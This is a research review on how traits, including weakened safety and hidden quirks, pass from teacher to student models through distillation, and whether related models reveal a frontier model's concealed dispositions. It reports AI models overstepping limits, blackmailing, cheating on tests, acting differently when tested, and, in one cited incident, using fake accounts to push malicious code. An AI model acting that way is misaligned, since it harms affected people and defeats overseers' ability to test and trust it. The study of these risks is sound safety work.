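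Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, came closer to a direct test. For about $12, they trained a Llama-3 8B model on only the text of 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful medical prompts, compared with 46% for Llama before the training and 66% for Meditron.

The student was less safe than its teacher. But the teacher itself failed on two thirds of harmful prompts, so it had little safety to pass on, and the student lost much of the safety Llama had at the start. Jahan and Sun did not train a control student on medical answers from another source, so any narrow medical dataset might have caused the same loss.

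The claim is plausible for the campaigns Anthropic describes, which mainly sought reasoning, coding and tool use. Such prompts rarely call for a refusal. Companies also screen requests with programs outside the model, and a student can't copy those programs by training on the model's answers. But the evidence doesn't show that a distilled model must end up unsafe, since its developer can add safety training afterward.

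### What distillation leaves behind

Losing a capability in distillation can also be useful. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous capability, but the usual methods only suppress it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that the suppressed capability does not transfer when the model is distilled into a new set of weights.

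Researchers pretrained a small model on English and Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous capability, and another on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random weights, to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. Both students learned to imitate it almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The result was the same when the researchers suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

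In practice, nobody has a perfect model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to make the teacher. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees Korean. A new student distilled from this teacher copied its English and its failure at Korean, and resisted relearning Korean much better than the teacher did. Distillation helped less with a poorer teacher, one whose unlearning had damaged addition and subtraction but left some multiplication intact.

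Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the teacher's own weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the weights intact, to 1, which replaces them entirely. Damaging the weights more makes the old capability harder to recover, but the repair takes more compute. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much compute.

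This is compatible with subliminal learning. The Korean-suppressing teacher's outputs show how a model behaves when it cannot use Korean, so a student with new weights cannot learn the language by imitating them. Most distilled chat models, however, start from pretrained weights and keep whatever knowledge those weights already hold. They may therefore lose a habit of refusing while keeping the knowledge that the refusals withheld from users.

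### Why quirks often pass more easily than refusals

A behavior passes to the student when the training prompts bring it out, or when it changes the teacher's answers to other prompts in ways the student can learn. A habit of deleting things first, or of writing tersely, can affect answers to almost any request. Refusal is a response to a particular kind of request, which a set of coding problems may not include. Even without such requests, Konig and colleagues found that weakened refusals passed to the student through answers to harmless prompts.

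Behaviors that depend on a rare trigger are harder to transfer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that refused almost every time a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, though students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit substantially more. Dang and colleagues trained an agent to destroy things only when it saw a trigger phrase, and its students did not learn to do so. However, the teacher had learned its trigger imperfectly, which weakens the evidence that such behaviors don't transfer.

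Adding harmful requests to the training data often helps, as we would expect if missing prompts are the problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares ordinary distilled reasoning with reasoning from a teacher prompted to pay attention to safety. The safety-prompted reasoning made all four tested models more resistant to attacks, with little effect on their reasoning skill. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety data from Qwen3-8B made a model distilled from R1 25.3% safer but noticeably worse at reasoning.

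A student does not necessarily copy all of a teacher's refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher until it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions, then used on-policy distillation to pass on its safety behavior. The students did not start refusing the harmless instructions.

Training a student on a teacher's safe answers to harmful prompts can still make the student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. After training on its answers, Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which could be chance.

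Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to answers that were safe but borderline, such as careful discussions of controversial history or unsafe roleplay. A language-model judge placed about a third of o1-mini's answers in this group. A small student may learn from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where o1-mini would have stopped. Removing these answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it, although the students' math skills still suffered.

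## Does an inherited trait fade, and can it be detected or removed?

Most experiments on inherited traits end with a single student. When developers train each new model on text from the last one, a trait could fade, persist or grow stronger over the generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one trait through ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*.

### Ten generations of number lists

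The researchers made three teachers by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short answers praising owls. Each teacher continued 30,000 random lists of numbers, and a filter kept only the continuations made up of digits and punctuation. The researchers then trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on these continuations, and that student wrote the numbers for the next one. Because every student started from the original weights, the preference for owls could reach it only through the numbers.

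Each model then answered 20 new questions that asked it to choose an animal, for example as the subject of a podcast episode. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, averaged over the three lineages. The original model did not mention owls in any of its 300 answers.

The preference fell most at the first step, probably because that was the only step where the training material changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the drops generally got smaller. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would slowly disappear or level off above zero.

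These lineages may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues picked two of their three main teachers for how much of their output passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their continuations that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The worst teacher left only 444 usable examples, and its students acquired almost no preference. Lack of data probably explains much of this. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, its students mentioned owls 3.9% of the time instead of 36.7%. The results also cover only one harmless trait in one model, trained with small adapters.

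### Expressed and internal traits

Counting owls measures only the trait that a model expresses. The researchers therefore also used an activation probe, which measures how far a model's internal activations have moved in the direction that the teachers' activations moved. For each teacher $r$, they calculated the average shift

$$d_r = \mathbb{E}_q\big[h(\text{teacher}_r, q) - h(\text{original}, q)\big]$$

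where $h$ is the residual stream at the last token of a question $q$ about animals. To score a model $M$ from the first lineage, they used the shifts of the other two teachers:

$$\hat v_1 = \frac{d_2 + d_3}{\lVert d_2 + d_3 \rVert}, \qquad \pi(M,q) = \hat v_1 \cdot \big[h(M,q) - h(\text{original},q)\big]$$

A positive score $\pi$ means that the model has shifted in the same direction as those teachers. The first teacher's own shift would be a less convincing reference because it includes accidents of that teacher's training run, and a student could score well by inheriting those without the preference. The three teachers learned from different samples of owl answers and started with different adapters, so what their shifts have in common is more likely to be the preference itself.

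By this measure, the trait faded much more slowly. At layer 24 of 28, the tenth generation kept 57.5% of its teachers' score. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three almost exactly. If that curve continued to hold, the hundredth generation would keep about 45%.

The two measures came apart when the researchers changed the system prompt. All the students had trained with Qwen's default prompt. These are the results for the tenth generation:

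| System prompt in the test | Answers that mentioned owls, by lineage | Questions with a positive probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 12, 11 and 15 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
| Empty prompt | 0, 0 and 0 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
| A prompt that names ChatGPT | 1, 0 and 2 of 60 | 20 of 20 |

With an empty prompt in place of the default text, the students never mentioned owls, but the probe stayed positive on every question. The three teachers still mentioned owls 75% to 87% of the time with the empty prompt, so the prompt itself doesn't prevent such answers.

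A positive score alone does not prove that a model has a hidden preference for owls. The preference did not pass on in the lineage that began with 444 examples, but that lineage also had positive scores under the default prompt, at 15% to 18% of its teacher's. Its scores under the empty prompt were close to zero.

Steering provided stronger evidence. The researchers measured how a tenth-generation student's activations differed from the original model's, then added this difference to the original model's activations as it answered. With an empty prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, almost as often as with the default prompt (21.1%). It never mentioned owls when the difference came from a lineage without the trait.

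The student's shift can therefore cause a model to mention owls under a prompt where the student itself never does. But the researchers measured that shift under the default prompt and added it at nearly the size of the layer's normal activations. Under the empty prompt, the student's own probe score was only about 30% of its score under the default prompt. The trait may still be present under the empty prompt but too weak to change an answer.

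### When repeated training strengthens a trait

The owl preference weakened from the first model in each lineage to the last. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied lineages whose training text openly shows the trait. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave models seven traits, including misalignment, flattery and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", and trained each new model on its predecessor's answers to people seeking advice. Another language model scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100.

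When every cycle started from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough examples, a mystical, effusive tone lasted at least 20 cycles. Traits rarely grew, and small changes to the setup could prevent the growth. In one series, the lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. None of ten repetitions with new random seeds reproduced the growth. When the models wrote documents instead of answers, a trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and the model with the strongest lucky trait answered mostly in emojis.

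Roe's traits could hold steady with a few hundred examples, while the owl preference declined even with many thousands of number lists. Open expressions of a trait may be easier to copy than faint patterns in digits. The two studies measured traits too differently for a direct comparison of their rates.

With DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse, and continued each cycle from the latest weights. The answers stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

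This setup resembles a company repeatedly updating one model on feedback from users who like flattery. Each round rewards moving further from the original model, rather than making another imperfect copy. Restarting each cycle from the original weights mostly prevented the trait from growing, so a developer can limit the risk by not stacking many rounds of preference training.

### Discovering a trait that nobody has named

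The activation probe requires teachers that are known to have the trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method called STIFLE that does not require knowing the trait. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes, while different tasks call for different skills. A developer fine-tunes separate copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher, then looks for a weight change common to all the copies.

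Averaging the changes is not enough, because distillation usually changes the weights more through skills than through the trait. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change in the weights and $S$ the covariance matrix, which records how the changes vary between datasets. The method estimates the trait's direction as

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

When directions vary independently, multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides the average change along each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three datasets move the weights by 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the average points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.005 and about 10.7. Dividing gives 200 for the trait and about 0.56 for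 the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait transfers more consistently than any skill, its strength does not depend on which skills a dataset uses, and the changes specific to individual datasets cancel out.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine favorite animals and ten tasks, such as listing minerals, summarizing news and solving math problems. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from the student's change in weights $\Delta$:

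$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u$$

Some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference with almost no loss of skill, although the researchers had no suitable measure of skill for the coding task.

A developer can identify the trait by making $\alpha$ much larger. Between about 5 and 8, the student mentioned the animal even when asked about something else, such as the capital of France. This is odd, because any $\alpha$ above 1 reverses the direction instead of strengthening it. The student's skill has also collapsed at these values, so they are useful only for identifying the trait.

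The method needs several varied datasets from one teacher and a training run for each. It always returns some direction, which could be a harmless habit of style. It might also miss a trait that passes through some datasets and not others. Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait is less worrying because students would not inherit it reliably. But a student could acquire a dangerous trait from a single dataset, and a backdoor can do harm even if it almost never shows. The experiments did not cover backdoors, and each teacher had the same system prompt for all ten tasks.

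Hadley and Gultepe suggest another way to audit the data. They found that the gradients from a steered teacher's text correlate with the vector used to steer the teacher. An auditor could look for this correlation, but only with a vector they already have.

### Where the signal sits

Madl argues that the right audit depends on which part of the network carries the trait. In the digit classifier, the hidden layers carry it, so an auditor can rely on the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's total shift. The auditor doesn't need to know what the trait is, but does need the teacher's weights from before and after the teacher acquired it.

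Madl then taught language models to favor a single word and left that word out of the student's loss. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability for the word still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. The student had learned this preference from related words with similar output vectors, such as "six" and "eight" when the favored word was "seven". Making the output vector for "seven" perpendicular to those of the related words removed almost all of the transfer and did not harm the model's predictions on ordinary text. This entanglement mechanism explains little of the transfer through number sequences, where Madl also found only a small effect.

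A preference for one word passed just as strongly to RedPajama-3B, a model with separate pretraining. A low cosine does not rule out transfer. In one comparison, the cosine was only a quarter as high for a student with a different base, but the word preference transferred at least as well.

After training, however, such a preference is easy to find. Madl compared students' token probabilities with those of control students and looked for the token whose probability had risen most. In Pythia, this scan ranked a student with a trait above one without it 99.9% of the time. The favored word was among the top five candidates for all 32 students tested in each of two model families. An auditor needs the control students but does not need to know the word in advance.

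The same scan could not identify sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Madl trained a student on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities, leaving words such as "yes" and "wrong" out of the loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. The scan flagged the student as unusual, but none of the words it flagged stood for sycophancy, and editing their output vectors did not change the behavior.

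Madl swapped parts between the student and the original model to locate the sycophancy. The behavior followed the student's internal layers, not its output weights. None of the audits could identify or remove it. The test used about 20 facts, and the training prompts contained similar factual claims, so the results do not show that sycophancy would pass as easily through unrelated text.

### What each remedy requires

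Some remedies need a description or examples of the trait, while others need only more data or another model. The table compares them.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Where it has failed or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting examples | A visible sign of the trait | Gemini's blackmail and date confusion survived |
| Using another teacher's answers | A teacher without the trait, and ideally the prompts that matter most | Acceptance of harm persisted until the developer replaced half or more of the answers |
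| Penalizing early changes (liminal training) | The original model | In the digit classifier, it mainly delayed the transfer |
| Limiting drift along the trait's direction, as Liu and colleagues did | Questions and answers that show the trait | It lowered Llama students' task accuracy |
| Projecting the trait's gradient out of each step | Examples of the trait | Tested on the digit classifier |
| Projecting out the shared change in weights | Several varied datasets from the teacher | Tested only on animal preferences in one model |
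| Editing a word's output vector | The word, which a scan can supply | No effect on sycophancy |

Filtering can fail even when it removes every example that a grader recognizes. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 teachers with hidden quirks. They deleted every answer in which a language model detected the quirk, but students trained on the remaining answers were about as likely to describe it when asked as students trained on the unfiltered set. One quirk was to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. Students learned about it even though every training example was a single exchange, which cannot show such a change.

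Rewording the training data does not reliably remove the trait either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

Prasanna and colleagues also compared several remedies in one setting. Their teacher was a Qwen model prompted to love owls, wolves or elephants, and their student was Llama-3.3-70B. The training data contained ordinary chat answers and solutions to olympiad math problems, with references to the animal filtered out. A good remedy would reduce the student's preference for the animal while keeping its math skill.

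| Remedy | Student names the animal | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Paraphrase the questions | 22% | 78% |
| Paraphrase the answers piece by piece | 11% | 73% |
| Paraphrase each answer as a whole | 5% | 53% |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times instead of 16,000 examples once | 2% | About the same as with no remedy |

Paraphrasing whole answers removed most of the preference, but also much of what the student would have learned about math. The paraphrases were often far shorter than the teacher's solutions. Repeating a small set of examples worked best, and it requires no knowledge of the trait. This result fits earlier findings that repeated examples transfer less of a trait than new ones. The researchers do not know why repetition weakens the transfer of the preference, so they are unsure whether it would also stop a more complex trait. A developer who wants to transfer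 many skills may also need far more than 1,000 examples.

Mixing in answers from a model without the trait was less useful here than in the Gemini study. Prasanna and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the data with answers the student model had written before training. This weakened the preference but also reduced the gain in math, since the student had less to learn from its own answers than from the teacher's.

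Penalizing early changes has a similar drawback in some models. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that this method, liminal training, cut the average rise in preference from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points when students learned from reasoning. However, Gemma's preference still rose by 4.14 points, and Llama gained 7 points less in math than with ordinary training.

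Blocking a trait without identifying it was also difficult in Madl's experiments. Making the output vectors less alike across the whole vocabulary ruined the model before it removed the favored word. Storing the weights at lower precision during training reduced the transfer of single words roughly 5- to 13-fold but barely affected sycophancy.

In inoculation prompting, the developer uses a system prompt to request the unwanted trait during training, then removes the prompt. The student is meant to learn the trait as a response to the prompt instead of as a default. In Prasanna and colleagues' tests, this preserved the gain in math and suppressed the preference when the prompt named the right animal. A prompt about loving animals in general was not specific enough, so the method offers little protection against an unknown trait.

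The researchers tested these students only with an ordinary assistant prompt. Vo and colleagues' results are a reason to also test them with the training prompt, because a trait absent under one prompt may return under another.

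## What can a smaller or derived model reveal about a frontier model?

A frontier model may recognize a safety test and behave well only while the test lasts. A weaker model is less likely to recognize the test, so if it has the same disposition, it might openly show behavior that the frontier model hides. Developers could then learn about the frontier model by studying a relative, meaning a model that shares its weights or training data or is connected to it by distillation.

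A smaller or derived model can reveal a disposition only if it is capable enough to act on the disposition but not capable enough to hide it, and for some dispositions there may be no such model. Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so we can't infer from its clean record what it would do if it noticed. Deleting files too readily takes little skill, so a small agent can reveal that habit. Sabotaging a research project over several weeks takes much more skill, and a model that can do it can probably also tell when someone is testing it.

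### How a relative could share a trait

| Relative | What it shares with the frontier model | Where a shared trait would come from | What the relative lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | The weights at the moment the developer saved it | Training before that moment | Everything that later training added or removed |
| SFT-only version | The pretrained base model and the SFT data | Pretraining or SFT | The effects of reinforcement learning |
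| Smaller distilled model | The frontier model's answers or probabilities, and often much of the pretraining data | The frontier model, or the common data | The frontier model's weights and some of its abilities |
| Predecessor that supplied training data | The answers it wrote for the frontier model's training | The predecessor | Anything new in the frontier model |
| Rival's model trained on the frontier model's outputs | Answers on the subjects the rival chose to collect | The frontier model | The weights, most of the training data, and the original developer's safety training |

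An earlier checkpoint, an SFT-only version and a predecessor all lack the frontier model's last round of reinforcement learning (RL), so they can't reveal a goal that first appeared in that round, but a model distilled from the finished frontier model could. OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins is a harmless example. It grew during RL for one personality, so an SFT-only version of the same model might not have shown it. The habit was still present in GPT-5.5, whose SFT data contained many mentions of goblins.

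Two related models can also share a trait because they were trained on the same texts, without either having learned it from the other. The weaker model may still be informative in that case, but so would any other model trained on those texts. A developer who wrongly concludes that the trait came from the teacher will also try the wrong fix, such as replacing a teacher whose answers did not cause it.

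### How much one observation is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a developer sees a 20% chance that its frontier model has some hidden disposition. The developer tests a weaker relative. If the frontier model has the disposition, the relative will show it 30% of the time, and if not, 3% of the time. Let $F$ mean that the frontier model has the disposition and $R$ that the relative shows it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the disposition in the relative raises the estimate to

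$$P(F \mid R) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.03 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.060}{0.084} \approx 71\%$$

If the relative doesn't show it, the estimate falls only to

$$P(F \mid \text{not } R) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.20}{0.70 \times 0.20 + 0.97 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.140}{0.916} \approx 15\%$$

The positive result is strong evidence because it is ten times as likely when the frontier model has the disposition. The negative result is weak evidence because it is likely either way, with a probability of 70% if the frontier model has the disposition and 97% if it doesn't.

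Changing the two rates changes what the developer can conclude:

| Situation | Relative shows it if the frontier model has it | Relative shows it if the frontier model lacks it | Estimate after seeing it | Estimate after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |
| The relative could easily have learned the trait elsewhere | 30% | 15% | 33% | 17% |
| A very close relative | 90% | 3% | 88% | 3% |
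| A very close relative, but half the risk comes from later RL | 46.5% | 3% | 79% | 12% |

If a very close relative doesn't show the disposition, the estimated chance that the frontier model has it falls from 20% to 3%. But this works only if the disposition would already be present in the relative. In the last row, half of the original 20% comes from RL that the relative never went through. The relative shows an inherited disposition 90% of the time and one that came from this RL 3% of the time, for an average of 46.5%. If the relative doesn't show the disposition, there is still a 12% chance that the frontier model has it, mostly because of the RL.

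### Gemini after SFT alone

The best case for letting a partly trained model stand in for the finished one comes from the study of Gemini that Google DeepMind published in June 2026. The researchers took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, trained them on Gemini's SFT data, and stopped there. They then compared these models with the production versions on several sets of tests:

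| Test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| ODCV, a benchmark for agents | How often the model broke a constraint to reach its target |
| Alignment dilemmas, each in a single prompt | How often the model made the wrong decision, and how often it seemed aware of being in a test |
| Refusal tests | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones |
| A programming task with a timing script the model couldn't edit | How often the model cheated instead of making its program faster |
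| 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio | Unwanted behaviors in the model's reasoning and answers |

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores on these tests, which surprised the researchers. An SFT-only version of Gemini therefore looks like the very close relative in the table above, at least for behavior common enough to affect a benchmark score.

The results on user prompts are weaker evidence than those from the other tests. Automatic raters looked for the unwanted behaviors, and the researchers think many of the answers the raters flagged were false alarms. If the raters wrongly flagged the same kinds of harmless answer from both models, the scores would look similar even if the models differed in the rare cases of real misbehavior.

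Google DeepMind warns against applying the finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. One commenter suggested caution because Google's RL for safety may not work very well. If so, an SFT-only version would be a poor guide to a model whose developer does this RL more effectively. Outsiders could test whether the finding holds for Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute has released its models from each stage of training.

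Another commenter asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone. The comparison isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't include the models before SFT. It also doesn't rule out that RL influences Gemini's behavior. If finished Gemini models wrote some of the SFT answers, whatever they learned from RL could reach the next model through SFT. Google DeepMind similarly says in its study of hereditary traits that once a teacher has acquired a behavior, for instance through RL, passing it on to later models is easier.

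The finding also provides only limited evidence about concealment. If the production model hid a disposition that the SFT-only version showed openly, the SFT-only version would have scored worse, and the researchers saw no such pattern. Either RL did not teach Gemini to hide anything that these tests could detect, or both versions hid it. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the two versions were similarly aware of being tested. The SFT-only version is a good stand-in for the production model partly because it is almost as capable, but this also makes it a poor example of a related model too weak to hide anything.

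Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognized that it was being tested, because it interpreted the test as a measure of strategic ability. A weaker relative that missed the cue would look safer than the frontier model, the opposite of what the argument from relatives would lead us to expect.

### Earlier checkpoints

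A checkpoint from before the final stages is a good guide only if its traits last through the rest of training. Tice and colleagues found that models behave worse after training on many synthetic documents about misaligned AI, and that documents about well-behaved AI may have the opposite effect. Building on this, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether such early training still makes a difference after the extensive RL that turns a model into a reasoner, using a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini.

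The effect held in multiple-choice questions and several kinds of chat, but not consistently in tests where the model acted as an agent. RL may have overwritten the effect there, or the documents may never have influenced agentic behavior much. Either way, a checkpoint's good behavior in conversation is weaker evidence of how the finished model will use tools, where most of the serious risks are, than of how it will behave in conversation.

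Earlier versions of a model can reveal risks that developers might miss if they tested only the final version. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that all the most severe incidents involved earlier versions of that model. These incidents show that the training process can produce reckless behavior, but not whether later training removed the underlying disposition or only made it less visible.

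A developer could use an early checkpoint to work out where to look for a trait inside the finished model. Vo and colleagues found the direction of the owl preference in models that expressed it and then detected the same direction in students that didn't. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who could detect a trait in a model's activations even on prompts where the model's behavior didn't show it. A developer could likewise find the direction associated with reckless behavior in an early checkpoint and measure it in the final model. This should work best for related models that share weights, since there is no reason to expect separately trained models to represent a trait in the same direction. Long RL could also change how the model represents the trait, so failing to find the direction would not prove that the trait was gone.

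Checkpoints can also mislead researchers about whether a set of training data is safe. A model's ability to acquire a trait and its ability to pass one on develop at different times, so an early checkpoint might train on the data without harm while the finished model picks up the trait.

### Students of the frontier model

A developer can train a small student solely to learn about its teacher. The student would take little compute to test and would have learned from the frontier model in its final form. But traits often fail to pass to such students. In the replication of the Gemini study, two small students picked up almost none of their teacher's tendency to blackmail, even though the teacher blackmailed in nearly every run. A developer who had tested only those students would have learned very little about the teacher.

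The strength of a trait in the student also doesn't reveal its strength in the teacher. After training on answers from other models, Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed more often than those models did and showed less date confusion. Tang and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in a small experiment with teachers trained on synthetic documents to prefer bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers preferred bears about as much, but their students acquired much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but weakened its transfer to students.

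The developer also needs something to compare the student with. In Tang and Yen's experiments, the harm-accepting teacher's influence was sometimes visible only when its students were compared with students of the unmodified teacher. A developer looking for an unknown trait in a frontier model has no version of that model known to be free of it. Students of another model could serve as controls, but the two teachers would differ in many ways, so the developer couldn't easily tell which differences between their students mattered.

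A rival's model trained on the frontier model's outputs is even weaker evidence about the frontier model. The rival usually starts from a different base model, trains it on text collected for particular skills, and then adds its own training. Outsiders rarely know how much of the data came from the frontier model or how a similar model would behave without it. If the rival's model behaves dangerously, the cause could be the frontier model's answers, the rival's other data, or a lack of safety training. If it behaves well, the rival may have fixed a problem that came from the frontier model. The frontier developer would learn more by training its own student and comparing it with a matched control.

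### Can a student reveal what its teacher conceals?

The strongest support for the argument would be an experiment in which a weaker student revealed a bad disposition that its teacher had acquired during ordinary training and hidden from testers. No such experiment seems to have been published.

Student models trained by Prasanna and colleagues could describe a teacher's hidden quirk even when the training answers had been filtered. This suggests that questioning a student can be a useful way to investigate its teacher. But the researchers had deliberately introduced these quirks, and a quirk such as growing more cheerful over a conversation gives a teacher no reason to deceive anyone. A model trying to avoid detection might be as careful when writing answers to train a student as it is when answering test questions.

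A student can also show weaker evidence of a trait than its teacher, as happened in the owl lineages. With an empty system prompt, the teachers still mentioned owls most of the time, but their distant students never did.

If a teacher hides a disposition by behaving well whenever it might be observed, its answers are mostly examples of good behavior. A student trained on them might learn the good behavior, the hidden disposition, or the habit of distinguishing tests from real use. The theorem about shared starting weights covers too little of the student's training to determine which it will learn. A student could therefore look honest even if its teacher is deceptive.

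Researchers could make the argument more reliable by replacing the invented rates in the Bayesian example with measured ones. They would plant known dispositions in some copies of a strong model, distill students from those copies and from copies without the dispositions, and count how often a student's behavior correctly shows whether its teacher had the disposition. However, training a model narrowly on one trait tends to leave unusually strong traces in its activations, so planted dispositions may be easier to pass on and detect than those that develop during ordinary training. A method that detects 90% of planted dispositions might detect far fewer natural ones.

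Shah and Farquhar write that an evaluation even a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important but seems very hard to build. Their team at Google DeepMind has instead built tests from real situations in the use of its models, where a model could commit sabotage that a well-behaved one almost never would. They guess that these tests won't catch a very competent schemer, a model that secretly works toward its own goals, but might catch an early one. An early schemer would matter mainly for what it implied about later models, so this approach, like the argument from relatives, treats one model as evidence about others.

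### Predecessors and their successors

A predecessor can be related to a frontier model through the training answers it wrote and through the people, methods and written guidelines that shaped both. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers choose for current models will, by default, strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though developers call their guidelines provisional. Similarly, Shah and Farquhar now think current Gemini models are probably enough like future systems capable of speeding up AI research that progress on aligning one has a good chance of carrying over to the other. Their team used to avoid working on current Gemini models, partly because they seemed poor analogies for future risks.

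That is a judgment about overall similarity, and it may not hold for a particular behavior. A difficult case arose when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

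Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. If better training explains the improvement, the incident is now mostly relevant to the older model. But if the newer models recognized the test, Mythos 5's behavior may predict theirs better than their own clean results do. Developers can use Mythos 5's behavior to decide what to look for in its successors, but they need new evidence from the successors to determine which explanation is right, preferably from tests that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work.

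### Related models in risk reports

Developers already use their older models as evidence when they judge the risk from new ones. In its summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluation group, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also extended this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. For those models, Anthropic would rely on the earlier assessment instead of making a new one.

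Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its February 2026 *Risk Report* give earlier models a more limited role. Both list experience with earlier models as one reason for the company's initial expectations, along with the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. Both then assess the new model separately. Much as in the Bayesian example, earlier models help set the starting estimate, and direct tests revise it.

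METR makes similar use of older models. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) drew on its measurements of the length of tasks that several Claude models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, could complete. These results informed its view of what recent Anthropic models can do and how readily they cheat, though METR had not collected them for the review.

One of the main claims in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this on four grounds. Its experience with prior models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experience with adversarially designed training and its review of the actual training processes each make it "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four grounds, which is reasonable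 only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

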